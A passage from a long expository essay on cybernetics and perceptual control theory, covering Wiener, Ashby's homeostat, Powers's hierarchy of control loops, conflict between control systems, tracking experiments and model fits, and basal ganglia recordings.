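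Wiener came closer to perception through movement in a passage about driving on an icy road. Drivers test how slippery the surface is by giving the wheel small, quick turns, too weak to cause a serious skid but strong enough for them to feel how the car responds, and they adjust their steering accordingly. If they waited to find out, they would learn it from a skid. Wiener called this method control by informative feedback. A machine could do the same by adding a weak, rapid signal to its normal output and using a filter to isolate the response. The method works only if the response to rapid changes is a good guide to the response to slow ones. The driver turns the wheel in order to sense how the car responds, and could not learn this by holding the wheel still.

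### Ashby's homeostat

In all of Wiener's examples, the loop is already connected correctly. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how a nervous system could find the right connections for itself. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) gives the example of a student who sees through a compound microscope that the object is too far to the right. The microscope reverses the image, so the student has to push the slide further right to centre the object. Nobody is born with the connections for this, but after a few days the student does it smoothly.

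The student's old habit produces feedback with the wrong sign. Pushing the slide to the left moves the image further right, so the student pushes left again, and the object soon leaves the field of view. Ashby's solution was a second, slower kind of feedback that alters the first. It monitors what he called essential variables, which must stay within limits if the system is to survive. Body temperature is an example. According to Wiener, a change of half a degree centigrade is generally a sign of illness, and a lasting change of five degrees is scarcely compatible with life.

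Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that worked this way. He had it working by March 1948 at Barnwood House, a psychiatric hospital in Gloucester. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the current that the unit sent to the others, so a push on one magnet disturbed all four. If the connections were suitable, the magnets returned to the middle. Otherwise, a magnet swung out to its limit and tripped a switch that changed some of the connections at random. This repeated until the machine reached an arrangement that kept every magnet within bounds.

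Ashby called such a system ultrastable. An ordinary stable system returns to its resting state after a push. An ultrastable one can also recover if someone reverses a wire, because the resulting instability starts a search for new connections. He compared the process with natural selection, because unstable arrangements destroy themselves, leaving the stable ones. The machine finds a working arrangement without a description of its surroundings, although Ashby and Roger Conant later argued in their good regulator theorem that every good regulator must be a model of what it regulates.

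Random search is hopeless in a large system if every part has to be right at the same time. If each of 100 parts has an even chance of being right, all of them will be right together about once in 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. If each part can be settled separately and then stay fixed, it needs two attempts on average. Ashby devoted several chapters to this problem and argued that the brain must contain many variables that stay constant for much of the time, which lets its parts adapt without upsetting one another.

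The homeostat showed that a machine can find the right connections without being told what they are. Ashby also claimed to have deduced what any adaptive system must be like, including that it must be "assembled largely at random". That is hard to accept, because Arthur Samuel's checkers program adapted even though he had specified its workings exactly. Wiener describes it in the 1961 preface to *Cybernetics*. The program adjusted the weight it gave to different features of the board according to whether it won, and after 10 to 20 hours of learning it could beat Samuel.

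### What the mathematics added

Uexküll attached no quantities to his arrows. With Wiener's methods, a researcher who knew how strongly an animal reacts to the smell of an enemy and how long it takes to respond could calculate whether it would settle at a safe distance or run back and forth. The sign of the feedback also distinguishes actions that reduce a cue from actions that merely lead to the next one, which Uexküll had called by the same name. Uexküll attributed the rules of behaviour to a factor that controls the body without belonging to it, but Ashby showed how a physical system could arrive at such a rule by trial and error.

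Wiener's calculations mostly assume linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output, but in 1961 he wrote that even the simple feedbacks had turned out to be far less linear than they first appeared. His equations also take the input as given, so they cannot explain why the tick responds to so few of the things around it, which was the question Uexküll cared about most.

No evidence has turned up that Wiener or Ashby drew on Uexküll. Neither the 1943 paper nor the index of *Cybernetics* mentions him. Wiener traced the theory of feedback to James Clerk Maxwell's study of steam-engine governors and to a 1946 textbook on servomechanisms. For the body's internal regulation he cited the physiologist Walter Cannon, who coined the word "homeostasis", and *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* describes Rosenblueth as Cannon's chief collaborator. Asaro,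 in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, counts Ashby, the German engineer Hermann Schmidt and Gerd Sommerhoff as independent discoverers of the same set of ideas, and Bissell dates Schmidt's work before Wiener's. Ashby did use the term "functional circuit", which closely resembles Uexküll's "functional circle", but anyone describing a loop by what it does might choose similar words.

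## Powers's theory that behaviour controls perception

The 1960 paper that introduced Powers's theory lists twelve works that gave him and his colleagues their key ideas. They include Wiener's *Cybernetics*, Ashby's *Design for a Brain*, a 1948 collection on teleological mechanisms, and Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's book on information theory. The others are three books on control engineering and analogue computers, two reports on people operating machines, and three books on the brain, two of them by the psychologist Donald Hebb. Neither Uexküll nor Dewey appears. Such a short list can't prove that Powers and his colleagues hadn't read them, but it gives no sign that Uexküll's functional circle led to Powers's control loop.

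Powers and Clark were physicists, and McFarland was a psychologist. In *How Perceptual Control Theory Began*, Mary Powers recounts that her husband had been an electronics technician in the Navy and read *Cybernetics* in his twenties. He then worked as a medical physicist for people who designed control systems and could teach him about them. He began graduate study in psychology at Northwestern University but left after a year, partly because the faculty could not understand his thesis proposal, and took a job with the university's astronomers. He wrote *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) in his free time, after throwing away at least one draft.

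### One control unit

Powers's basic unit has the same parts in a driver keeping a car in its lane as in the person feeling along the dark hallway. The input function supplies a perceptual signal for the car's position, and the comparator and output function turn any error into a movement of the steering wheel. The steering gear, tyres and road make up a fourth function, the environment function, which turns that movement into a new position.

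A control system does not need a separate part for each of these functions. In some devices the output stage responds directly to the difference between two signals, with no separate comparator. The controlled variable need not be a single physical quantity either. In *The Study of Living Control Systems*, Marken gives the example of Romeo controlling his distance from Juliet, which depends on where each of them is.

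The unit works only with its own signals. If a warped windscreen shifts the driver's view to one side, the driver will keep the shifted view centred and the car will run off-centre. This is why Powers wrote that behaviour controls perception, not that it controls the world. Powers and colleagues wrote that even the most complex human control systems "cannot even know what is going on 'out there.'"

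The theory explains much less about how the perceptual signal arises. In *PCT and Beyond*, which attempts to extend the theory to machines that communicate, Moore (2016) observes that Powers seems to assume a fairly direct transformation from sensation to perception. In a 2021 interview on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 119 Henry Yin*), the neuroscientist Henry Yin, who applies the theory to the brains of mice, calls the input function by far the most complex part of a control system in the brain. The signal runs upwards from the senses, and the loop closes only when the driver acts, so this part of the theory resembles the accounts of perception that Ahissar and Assa call open-loop.

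### Systems that set goals for other systems

Many muscles act on the same joint, so a loop that controls one of them will disturb the others, and something has to coordinate them. A higher system could not do this by adding its own force, because the lower loops would cancel that force as a disturbance. Powers and colleagues concluded that a higher system can act only by changing the reference values of lower ones, so its output is "not a muscular force, but a goal". Only the lowest systems, which they identified largely with the spinal reflex loops, act on the outside world.

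Powers and colleagues described demonstrations of this that need only two people. One holds an arm out and tries to keep it steady while the other gives it a sharp push down. The arm springs back, and electrical recordings from the muscles show that it does so actively. The first person then tries to swing the arm down as soon as they feel the push. The arm still springs up before it swings down, because the lower system corrects the push before the higher system has time to change the lower one's reference value.

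In another version, the person swings the arm sideways to touch the partner's fingertip, which jumps four or five inches at the moment of the push. The arm goes to where the fingertip was, almost stops, and then makes a slower correction. Stopping a learned sequence takes even longer. Someone following a fingertip round a circle about once a second carries on for nearly half a second after the fingertip stops.

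These delays fit a hierarchy, but almost any theory would predict that a complicated judgement takes longer than a reflex. The arm springing the wrong way is better evidence. A reflex that kept its old reference value would go on to resist the downward swing, and it evidently doesn't. However, the nervous system might switch the reflex off instead of changing its reference value.

The demonstrations also show how hard it is to assign a task to a level. The authors asked people to tell apart two sequences of a moving spot, "left, left" and "right, left". They expected the reaction time for sequences, about 0.4 to 0.45 seconds, but got about 0.3 seconds, because the first jump was enough to give the answer. That explanation is sensible, but it lets the theory's proponents reassign a task to a lower level whenever people respond faster than expected.

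### Driving to work

Powers and his colleagues proposed six levels in 1960. The book had nine, and the theory now has eleven. The table uses a drive to work to illustrate the eleven levels, from the most abstract to the most basic.

| Level | What the driver might keep at a reference value |
|---|---|
| System concept | Being a conscientious employee |
| Principle | Punctuality |
| Program | Taking the usual road, or another if it is blocked |
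| Sequence | Checking the mirror, signalling, changing lane |
| Category | Being in an "exit lane" |
| Relationship | The car's position between the lane markings |
| Event | One complete bend |
| Transition | How fast the view swings across the windscreen |
| Configuration | The position of the arms |
| Sensation | The felt effort of turning the wheel |
| Intensity | The tension in each muscle |

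The driver's idea of a good employee sets a high value for punctuality, which leads to a program for getting the car to work by nine. The program selects sequences such as changing lane, and these set particular positions on the road. If a gust then pushes the car to the right, the relationship between car and lane no longer matches its reference value. The system controlling that relationship changes the reference value for how fast the view swings, which requires changes in arm position, effort and finally muscle tension. The value for punctuality and the route stay the same. But a closed road produces an error in the program, and the driver turns onto another road.

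A higher system can also change the reference value of a lower one. In *Book Review* (2017), a review of Powers's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes keeping a steady distance from the car in front. On an icy road he would keep a longer distance. He would still control it in the same way, but a higher system that controls the risk of an accident would have raised the reference value for distance.

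The list of levels is the least secure part of the hierarchy. Powers derived it largely by examining his own experience. According to Mary Powers, he called the levels personal and possibly idiosyncratic, and was dismayed to see people memorise them as the final word.

The order of the levels has changed too, with relationships above sequences in 1960 and 1973 but below them now. The 1960 demonstration of a relationship asked people to follow a rule for choosing between two circular movements, such as adding one more lower circle after each upper one. People reacted more slowly to a change in this rule than to a change in a single sequence. This would count against the present order if the rule were a relationship, but it is probably what Powers later called a program. In that case, the 1960 result is no longer evidence about relationships.

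### Memories as reference values

Powers and colleagues proposed that reference values come from memory. Each unit records its own perceptual signal, and a signal from a higher system selects one of these recordings for the unit to use as its reference. The driver's standard for a well-placed car is therefore a record of how the road once looked from a well-placed car. Combining recordings can produce goals that the person has never experienced. Powers and colleagues admitted that the recording works by a means "neither we nor anyone else understands".

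The same recordings make imagination possible. If the recalled signal goes up to the higher system in place of a current perception, that system immediately receives the input it specified, and the person imagines the result without acting.

The recorded signal has to enter the next level up rather than the unit's own input function, because it has already passed through that function. If the function squares its input *x*, the recording holds *x*², and a second pass would produce *x*⁴, which is the wrong value.

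By 1973 Powers had added two switches to each unit. According to Moore, their settings let a unit control a variable in the ordinary way, imagine, observe without acting, or control a variable automatically without higher levels perceiving it. The switches don't explain what stops a hungry person from settling for an imagined meal. The 1960 paper supposed that the brain somehow adjusts the mixture of imagined and current signals, and invited suggestions.

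### Learning by reorganization

The hierarchy can deal with a gust or a closed road, but if a car's steering suddenly works backwards, the hierarchy's connections have to change. Powers and colleagues proposed that a separate system, present from birth, makes these changes. It monitors "intrinsic" variables such as those behind hunger. Their reference values must be genetic, because the system has to work before the person has learned anything. When an intrinsic variable departs from its reference value, the system starts changing the hierarchy, probably at random, at a rate roughly proportional to the error. As the error shrinks, the changes slow down, and the current arrangement tends to stay.

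The idea closely resembles Ashby's ultrastability. In their notes on Ashby's book, however, the authors direct readers to his way of testing variables and his discussion of feedback loops, and do not mention ultrastability.

Powers and colleagues reported signs of reorganization in an experiment that was still under way, in which people had to master five orders of skill one after another. Reaction times fell in steps, and just before each drop they became longer and more erratic. This pattern fits the theory, but it would also fit people deliberately trying out new methods, and the paper gives no figures. They also proposed that a system is conscious while reorganization is acting on it, and suggested that readers try describing in detail how they tie their shoelaces while tying them.

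Random change can be faster than it sounds because it can approach an answer in steps. The bacterium *E. coli* reaches food by tumbling in a random new direction whenever its surroundings get worse. In 1989 Marken and Powers reported that people who had to steer towards a target on a screen in a similar way were up to 70 per cent as efficient as if they had moved in a straight line. The result shows that a single signal of better or worse can guide random changes. It doesn't show that such a signal could rewire a brain in time to be useful, because the screen had only two dimensions and a brain has vastly more connections that might need to change.

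The theory also places few restrictions on which variables can be intrinsic. The 1960 papers suggest that they might include the average rate of stimulation or the average error in the whole hierarchy. This would help explain why a well-fed person learns chess, but a theory with so few restrictions could account for almost any learning after the fact.

### When two systems want different values

Suppose the driver is late and the road is wet. One system wants a speed of 60 miles an hour and another wants 40. Let both act on the speed *p* with the same gain *G*, and measure their pushes and the disturbance *d* in miles an hour, as though each simply added to the speed. The equations for the hallway then become

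p = G(60 − p) + G(40 − p) + d

and therefore

p = (100G + d)/(1 + 2G)

The first two rows of the table show the result with no disturbance. In the third row, a passenger who wants to arrive on time presses on the accelerator and holds the speed at 55.

| Case | Speed | Push from the system that wants 60 | Push from the system that wants 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 50 | 49.5 | +525 | −475 |
| Gain 100 | 49.8 | +1,025 | −975 |
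| Gain 50, passenger holds the speed at 55 | 55 | +250 | −750 |

The speed settles near the middle, so neither system reaches its target. Each pushes about nine times as hard as the system aiming for 60 would need to on its own, and nearly all of that effort goes into cancelling the other. Doubling the gain roughly doubles the wasted effort, so the better two systems are at controlling, the worse their conflict becomes. The passenger's help also backfires, because the driver's push towards 60 falls by half and the push towards 40 grows, as if the driver had been trying to stay at 49.5. Powers and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why willpower and authoritarian pressure seldom have lasting effects.

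Real systems have limited output. If neither can exceed 100 units, their outputs cancel completely at any speed between 42 and 58, and outside forces determine the speed within that range.

In the authors' own version, the two systems set conflicting reference values for a third system below them. That lower system still works well, and it holds its variable at a compromise they called the "virtual reference level". From this they drew a rule for therapists that a person who rigidly repeats a sequence has a conflict one level above sequences. Changing the sequence will only shift the problem, so that compulsive handwashing might become compulsive bead-telling. Powers later developed a therapy called the method of levels, which helps people keep their attention on the higher systems in conflict.

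The 1960 demonstration of conflict is less convincing than the algebra. One person follows another's joined forefingers, which then separate and move differently. The follower commonly ends up between them, but someone given unclear instructions might do that too, and the authors could not predict which of several reactions a given person would show.

### The quarrel over Wiener's diagram

Powers and his colleagues at first noted only in passing that what Wiener called the "input" was their reference level, but by 1971 Powers regarded the label as a disaster. In *Living Control Systems II*, a collection of his unpublished papers, he called Wiener's model "a strategic error" because it let psychologists fit feedback into stimulus-response theory. His example was a 1964 textbook in which Hebb explained feedback as a series of stimuli and responses, with each response altering the next stimulus.

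In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, Powers (1978) explained in full why psychologists misread Wiener's diagram. The "input" enters a subtractor from the left, the error drives the machinery that produces an "output" on the right, and a feedback path runs from the output back to the subtractor. The input is the reference signal, and the senses belong where the feedback path leaves the output, but a psychologist naturally takes the input for a stimulus, the output for behaviour and the feedback for a minor refinement. The diagram also omits disturbances. Engineers show the reference as an input because a customer has to set it, as people set a thermostat. In an organism, the reference comes from inside, and nobody else has direct access to it.

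The word "output" causes similar trouble. Powers (1993) explains in *The Dispute Over Control Theory* that engineers use it for the quantity the customer cares about. The output of a heating system is then the temperature of the room, not the heat that leaves the furnace. A psychologist who takes "output" in the diagram to mean movement will conclude that organisms control their movements, which Powers denies.

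Yin made much the same case on Brain Inspired in 2021. He said the mistake lies in treating the reference as an input from a user or experimenter, not in the equations of control. He added that most reference signals in the nervous system change all the time, apart from a few such as the one for body temperature.

Wiener's and Powers's accounts use the same mathematics. The hallway equations hold whether the person, an engineer or a thermostat's owner chooses the reference value. Powers wrote in 1993 that his diagram was Wiener's with details added and the parts rearranged, and that where to draw the line between system and environment "means little in engineering". Moore calls the two structures "effectively identical" except that the reference is intrinsic in Powers's. A newcomer to the group's discussions, writing in Closed Loop, saw no contradiction. He wrote that when someone drives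 a car, the input is the path to follow and the output is the car's position.

A driver decides whether to follow the road and how far from the kerb to stay. Powers describes a helmsman who holds the compass a few degrees east of the intended course to allow for the difference between magnetic and true north. If the needle returns to the same few degrees east after every gust, the helmsman is controlling it well around a reference value he chose, but an experimenter who takes the marked course as the reference value will record a constant error. In laboratory tracking tasks, experimenters tell people where to hold the cursor, then analyse the results as if their own goal were part of the apparatus.

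So the dispute is about who sets the reference, and Powers and Yin are right about this for organisms. Wiener is harder to blame, because his account of picking up a pencil starts with what the person wills, which puts the goal inside the person. The criticism applies more to the 1943 paper, in which the goal is an object that sends out signals, than to the diagram.

Powers's historical claim that such mistakes kept cybernetics from transforming psychology is weaker still. He gave examples of misreadings but did not show how common they were, and there are other explanations. According to Mary Powers, Wiener and the scientists at the main cybernetics conferences were more interested in information and communication than in control.

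### A small following

Powers recalled in 1989 that he and his colleagues had expected to find support easily, because the theory seemed to them nearly self-evident. But its followers did not hold their first meeting until 1985, and a year later their mailing list had between sixty and seventy names. Powers attributed the slow acceptance to the size of the change he was asking for, since psychologists who explain behaviour by reinforcement could hardly accept a theory in which reinforcement does not exist. In 1993 he still called the theory a minority position.

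Powers's theory has had some influence since. Mansell and Carey (2015), in *A perceptual control revolution?*, credit it as the basis of two theories in sociology and report that researchers have used it to model how rats and cockroaches protect their food from thieves. They advocate the theory but acknowledge strong objections to it, notably from the psychologists Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke. According to Moore, many robot builders are control engineers who take negative feedback for granted and have seen no particular benefit in Powers's version.

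IAPCT's *Objections to PCT Answered* records two further objections that psychologists have often raised. The first is that feedback is too slow for many kinds of behaviour. The arm that springs back shows that some loops are fast, but a movement like the snake's strike may be over before any correction could arrive. The second is that animals can move without sensation from their limbs. An animal may still see a limb that it cannot feel, so this counts against the theory only when every relevant sense is missing.

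Alexander read the book as an outsider and said he only partly understood it. He found the lower levels convincing because they explain how a person can decide to walk to the fridge without thinking about the dozens of muscles involved. They also gave him the clearest account of tremors he had met, although he noted that Powers wrongly traced the tremor of Parkinson's disease to systems in the brainstem, when the damage is usually elsewhere. He was sceptical about the higher levels, writing that it is much harder to see what it means to control "communism" than to control the distance to the next car.

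*Book Review* mainly objects that claims about the higher levels of Powers's theory cannot be proved or disproved. Suppose Lenin is controlling for communism. If someone hides his pen and paper, he should find another way to promote it. But if he becomes a rock star instead, a supporter of the theory can say that he was really controlling for social status.

The objection applies to some of the theory's claims more than others. In the example, the proposal that Lenin was controlling for communism has failed, and a new proposal about status would make different predictions. Researchers can test a proposed variable by disturbing it, provided that they name it beforehand and can measure it, though nobody has a unit for measuring communism. Powers also warned against assuming that every action is control, and his 1978 analysis allows for organisms that merely respond to stimuli. But no series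 of failed guesses could refute the general claim that a person is always controlling something.

Defenders of the theory can also explain away a variable that does not return to its reference value in several ways. The control system may have reached its limit, be in conflict with another system, be running in imagination or be reorganizing. Powers and colleagues added another explanation when they wrote that an observer who cannot perceive the variable a person is controlling will see no order in that person's behaviour.

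Each excuse is legitimate only if some independent sign shows that it applies. Conflict has a fairly good sign, because when one of the two opposed systems is removed, the other's extreme push should no longer be held back. In the driver's case, if the road dried and the wish for 40 disappeared, the car should lurch forward before settling near 60.

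## Tracking experiments and brain recordings that test Powers's model

Most experiments on Powers's theory use the distance between two marks on a screen, because it is easy to measure. A person uses a joystick, mouse or handle to keep a cursor level with a target, usually for about a minute. In the compensatory version of the task, the target stays still while a computer pushes the cursor with a smooth, irregular disturbance. In the pursuit version, the target moves, and the computer may disturb the cursor as well. The person sees the cursor, whose position is the sum of the disturbance and the handle's position, but never sees the disturbance itself.

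*An investigation of the proof-of-concept for a perceptual control approach*, Parker's 2018 doctoral thesis, reviews two compensatory tracking studies in which the handle's movements correlated at about −0.98 with the hidden disturbance, but only between 0 and 0.1 with the visible cursor. This is hard to explain if the cursor is a stimulus and the hand's movement is a response to it, because the hand mirrors a disturbance the person cannot see.

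However, the high correlation is partly arithmetic. If the handle and the disturbance add up to a cursor that hardly moves, each must nearly mirror the other, whatever is happening in the person's brain. The correlation measures how well people control the cursor. To find out how they do it, researchers need a model that makes the same mistakes as a person.

### Gain, delay and overshoot

The equations for the hallway described a loop that had already settled, but a tracking model also has to describe how the hand moves from moment to moment. Let *T* be the position of the target, *c* the cursor, *o* the handle and *d* the disturbance. The perceptual signal *p* is the distance from target to cursor, c − T, and the reference value *r* is zero for someone who wants the two level. A simple version of the model is

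c = o + d

do/dt = k[r − p(t − τ)]

In the second equation, the handle's speed equals the error τ seconds earlier times a gain *k*. The handle's position is therefore the running total of past errors, so the person acts as an integrator. If the disturbance is constant, the handle keeps moving until no error is left.

A moving target leaves an error. To keep up with a target moving at 2 cm/s, the cursor must move at the same speed, so *k* times the gap must equal 2 cm/s. With *k* = 5 per second, the cursor follows 0.4 cm behind and passes each point 0.2 seconds after the target. The delay τ does not affect this gap, because a constant gap was the same size τ seconds ago. A disturbance that drifts at 2 cm/s while the target stands still produces the same 0.4 cm error.

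A higher gain would reduce the gap, but the delay limits how high the gain can go. Suppose that τ is 0.2 seconds, *k* is 5 and the target suddenly jumps 1 cm. The cursor stays still for 0.2 seconds and reaches the target at 0.4 seconds. Because its movement depends on the error 0.2 seconds earlier, it continues to 0.5 cm past the target at 0.6 seconds before turning back. The table shows the results for other gains with the same delay.

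| Gain k (per second) | Distance behind a target moving at 2 cm/s | First overshoot after a 1 cm jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 cm | Almost none |
| 5 | 0.4 cm | 0.5 cm |
| 7 | 0.29 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 8 | Never settles | 1.1 cm, and later swings grow |

The loop becomes unstable when the gain k times the delay τ exceeds π/2, which for a delay of 0.2 seconds means a gain above about 7.9 per second. When the error oscillates regularly, the output of an integrator lags it by a quarter of a cycle. If the delay adds another quarter, each correction arrives half a cycle late, when the error has changed sign, and makes the error worse. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this happens when a cycle lasts 0.8 seconds. At that frequency, the loop multiplies the size of each swing by about k/7.9, so the swings die away if the gain is below 7.9 and grow if it is above.

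Some fitted versions add a leak, which removes a fraction of the accumulated output at each step. They may also let the reference value differ from zero, to allow for someone who habitually holds the cursor a little high.

### Predicting one person's movements

Parker and his colleagues fitted such a model to 20 adults in an experiment published in 2017, which is also a chapter of the thesis. Each person used a joystick to follow an irregularly moving target in 45 one-minute runs. The researchers used the first 15 runs to estimate each person's gain, delay, leak and reference value. They then tested how well the model predicted that person's movements in 15 more runs on the same day and another 15 at least a week later, all with new target patterns.

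The predicted cursor position was off by an average of 2.05 per cent of the target's range on the first day and 1.82 per cent a week later. The error on the runs used for fitting was 1.85 per cent, so the model predicted new runs about as accurately as it fitted the original ones. The fitted values stayed fairly stable within each person. Gain was the most stable and differed most from one person to another.

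These errors look less impressive beside a simple baseline. The researchers had set the difficulty for each person so that their cursor strayed from the target by less than 3 per cent. A model that just put the cursor on the target would have had about the same error as the person did, so the fitted model improved on a fairly good guess. Parker notes that in tracking studies generally, any model that follows the target well will fit a skilled person well.

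The evidence that the model captures differences between individuals is also modest, because most of its success comes from what skilled trackers have in common. When the researchers predicted each person's movements with models fitted to the other 19 people, the average error rose only from 2.05 to 2.11 per cent on the first day, and from 1.82 to 1.91 per cent a week later. The increase was statistically reliable, and remained among the 13 people who had tracked at the same difficulty.

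Parker and his colleagues also concluded that the reference value is an essential part of the model, because the size of the fitted value helped to explain the size of the model's error. That relationship doesn't show whether the model's predictions would get worse without a reference value. A fitted value slightly above or below zero might also reflect how a person judges that two marks are level, or a bias in the joystick, rather than a goal.

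In an earlier and harder test, W. T. Bourbon fitted the model to people who followed a target moving back and forth at constant speed, and later tested it on irregular targets with a hidden disturbance added to the cursor. According to Parker's review, the predictions remained very accurate after one year and, in a second study, after five. Because the conditions changed, this is better evidence than repeating the same task would have been, but Bourbon was the only participant in the five-year study.

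### Thirteen studies and 53 people

Parker's systematic review, published in 2020, found 13 studies that had simulated tracking with a PCT model. The studies had 53 participants in total, 20 of them from the experiment just described. In five studies, the only participant was an author. At most four studies tested a model on data that had not been used to fit it, and only one used a computer routine to find the best parameter values. The reported correlations between model and person ranged from 0.961 to 0.999, but Parker warns that fitting and testing on the same runs probably inflated some of them.

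The highest correlations between the model's movements and a participant's are not always the best evidence for the model. Midway through a run in 1989, Powers, the only participant, stopped holding the cursor on the target and moved it in a pattern of his own. He then calculated from his movements the changing reference value that would have produced them and put it into the model. The model's movements correlated at 0.998 with his own. This shows that the equations can represent a changing intention, but a close match was expected because the reference value came from the movements themselves.

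Other studies tested the model harder. In 1989 Marken and Powers reversed the effect of the handle on the cursor partway through a run, which turned negative feedback into positive feedback. For about half a second people kept pushing the wrong way and the cursor moved away from the target, but then they reversed their movements and regained control. A control loop with a fixed sign would make the same error but could not recover from it, and half a second seems too short for a random search through new connections. Marken and Powers used a model with two levels.

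Three studies compared control models with open-loop models, in which the target's position directly determines the hand's movement. When the target moved regularly and nothing disturbed the cursor, an open-loop model did slightly better. When a hidden disturbance pushed the cursor, the open-loop models failed because they had no way to respond to it. This is good evidence for feedback, but most current theories of movement combine feedback with prediction, and Parker found no adequate comparison with a theory of that kind. The studies also had not modelled both the delay in a person's response and a target regular enough to anticipate. Parker's thesis begins to do this with a model that adds the target's speed to its perceived position.

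The largest gap concerns learning, because none of the 13 studies modelled reorganization, Powers's proposed process of random change guided by error. One study estimated a single person's gain second by second over six minutes and found that it rose with practice, but almost any theory of learning would predict that people get better at correcting errors as they practise.

Mansell and Huddy (2018), in *The Assessment and Modeling of Perceptual Control*, defend fitting models to one person at a time. They cite a simulation in which Powers created many artificial individuals who each worked harder when rewards fell, but who differed in how sensitive they were to reward. When Powers plotted effort against reward across the group, effort appeared to rise with reward, the opposite of what was true of every member. A theory of how individuals work therefore needs to fit individuals, and a few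 people studied thoroughly can be informative. But a theory's developers are still not good participants, because they know what the model predicts and have had unusual amounts of practice.

### The engineers' version of the loop

Engineers had models of people controlling machines long before most of these studies. The best known is the crossover model, which Duane McRuer and Henry Jex described in a 1967 review. Mulder, Pool and colleagues write in *Neuroscience Perspectives on Adaptive Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2022) that the model captures in simple terms how people adapt to different compensatory tasks, and that designers have used it for decades to tune manual controls.

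The crossover model describes the person and the machine together. Over the frequencies that matter most for stability, the pair behave like one integrator with a gain and a delay. In the usual tracking experiment, the cursor moves in direct proportion to the handle, so the machine contributes only a fixed multiplier and the person must supply the integrator. The result matches the equation for *k* and τ above, except for the leak and the reference value. Because the two models make practically the same prediction in this task, a close fit cannot favour Powers's theory over the crossover model.

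The crossover model and a PCT model with a fixed integrator make different predictions when the handle sets the cursor's speed instead of its position. The machine now integrates, and the crossover model predicts that a practised person will stop integrating and respond roughly in proportion to the error. A PCT model that kept its own integrator would put two integrators in the loop, and any delay would make that loop unstable. Powers's theory can deal with this if reorganization changes the person's output function or if another level of control takes over. Those are reasonable additions, but a fit to the ordinary task provides no evidence for them.

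Powers's version is still distinctive in that the person sets the reference value. People can do this in experiments where they hold the cursor at a chosen distance from the target, but an engineer could represent the same behaviour with an added constant. How well a model fits the data does not show where that constant comes from.

Mulder and colleagues argue that researchers in their field have concentrated too much on compensatory tracking by feedback alone, a criticism that also applies to much of the PCT work. They consider such tracking the exception in human control, because people can usually see where they are heading, as a driver sees the road ahead, and they adapt when the vehicle changes. They think understanding of this adaptation has advanced little since a 1969 review.

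A good average fit can also hide details of how people move. Miall, Weir and Stein, in *Visuomotor tracking with delayed visual feedback*, studied five people and a rhesus monkey as they followed unpredictable targets with a joystick. Both species corrected their errors in separate steps with pauses between them, about 2.3 times a second in the people and 1.3 in the monkey. When the experimenters delayed the display of the joystick's position, corrections became less frequent in a predictable way, and they concluded that delays in the feedback loop determine how often corrections occur. A feedback loop should correct itself more slowly when its delay grows, but the smooth integrator above would not stop and start while the target keeps moving, so it must be incomplete.

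Researchers can use a fitted control-loop model to measure people's tracking without deciding between the theories. NYU Shanghai's *How Control Theory Sheds Light on the Brain’s Visual-Motor Abilities* (2025) describes a review by the neuroscientist Li Li of eye and hand tracking in athletes, action video game players and people with Parkinson's disease. The models separate a person's sensory delay from their feedback gain and anticipation. Two people who make equally large errors may therefore have different problems, with one responding too late and the other too weakly.

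### One button, three perceptions

The simple tracking model has only one level. Powers's hierarchy also predicts that people need more time to control more complex perceptions. The 1960 demonstrations supported this, but they often required different movements for different levels. Marken, Mansell and Khatib (2013), in *Motor Control as the Control of Perception*, removed that difference by having people control every perception with one button.

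Circles or squares of three sizes appeared one after another at four positions around a ring. The shape, the direction of motion around the ring, and the order of the sizes could each change independently. In each trial, a student had to keep one of these features in a stated condition, such as "circle", "clockwise" or "small, medium, large". At random moments the program switched the feature to its opposite, and the student could switch it back by pressing the mouse button. The researchers measured how much of the trial the feature spent in the stated condition.

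Sixteen students took part, but the analysis excluded two because they had scored below the chance level of 50 per cent on several trials. Each image lasted 50, 100, 200 or 450 milliseconds. At the fastest rate, students controlled shape better than motion, and motion better than sequence. Control of motion improved as the images slowed to 100 and then 200 milliseconds. Control of sequence improved significantly only when the images slowed from 200 to 450 milliseconds.

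Marken and colleagues contrasted their theory with theories in which the brain computes a chain of commands to the muscles. They argued that these theories attribute the extra delay in complex behaviour to producing the movement, and so predict no difference when the movement is always a button press. The results rule out the idea that the press alone limits performance. But a theory about how people plan finger movements is compatible with people recognising a sequence more slowly than a circle. The paper acknowledges that earlier experiments had already found that complex stimuli take longer to identify. A person who only reacted to each change would also show the same pattern.

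One might object that motion and sequence take longer to see because they require at least two images, whereas a shape needs only one. Marken and colleagues reply that a single new image is enough to reveal a change in any of the three, if the person has been following the display. This answers the simplest form of the objection, but remembering the previous images may still get harder as they speed up, which would again be a limit on perception in general.

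The experiment also tests only half of the hierarchy. The results fit a hierarchy of perceptions, but they do not test whether higher systems set reference values for lower ones, as they do in Powers's full theory. In the model that Marken and colleagues drew for this task, the systems for shape, motion and sequence all operate the button through the same output, and none sets a reference value for another.

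One study in Parker's review comes closer to testing that chain. In 1986 Marken asked people to keep three cursors evenly spaced by moving two game paddles, even when each paddle also disturbed the other's cursor. He simulated their movements with two upper systems that set reference values for two lower ones. The simulated and actual cursors correlated at 0.98. The two-level arrangement evidently works, but this close match does not show that the brain has the same two levels.

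### Position and velocity in the brain

Henry Yin's laboratory at Duke University has looked for these levels in the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures needed for normal movement. Their main input region is the striatum, and one of their main output regions is the substantia nigra pars reticulata, or nigral output region, whose cells inhibit other parts of the brain. The neighboring pars compacta contains cells that send dopamine to the striatum and die in Parkinson's disease.

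*The role of opponent basal ganglia outputs in behavior*, by Yin, proposes that the basal ganglia are the transition level of the hierarchy, which controls how fast a perception changes. The striatum would compare the body's target velocity with its actual velocity. The accumulated error would become the nigral output, which would set the position that lower systems hold. In the tracking model, the person with the joystick also adds up velocity errors to get a position.

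The proposal grew out of recordings in which activity in striatal cells tracked the velocity of a mouse's movements and activity in nigral output cells tracked its position. For *Beyond reward prediction errors* (2015), Barter, Li and colleagues, with Yin as senior author, then recorded from dopamine cells. They hypothesized that dopamine sets the gain of the velocity controller, in which case activity in dopamine cells should also track velocity.

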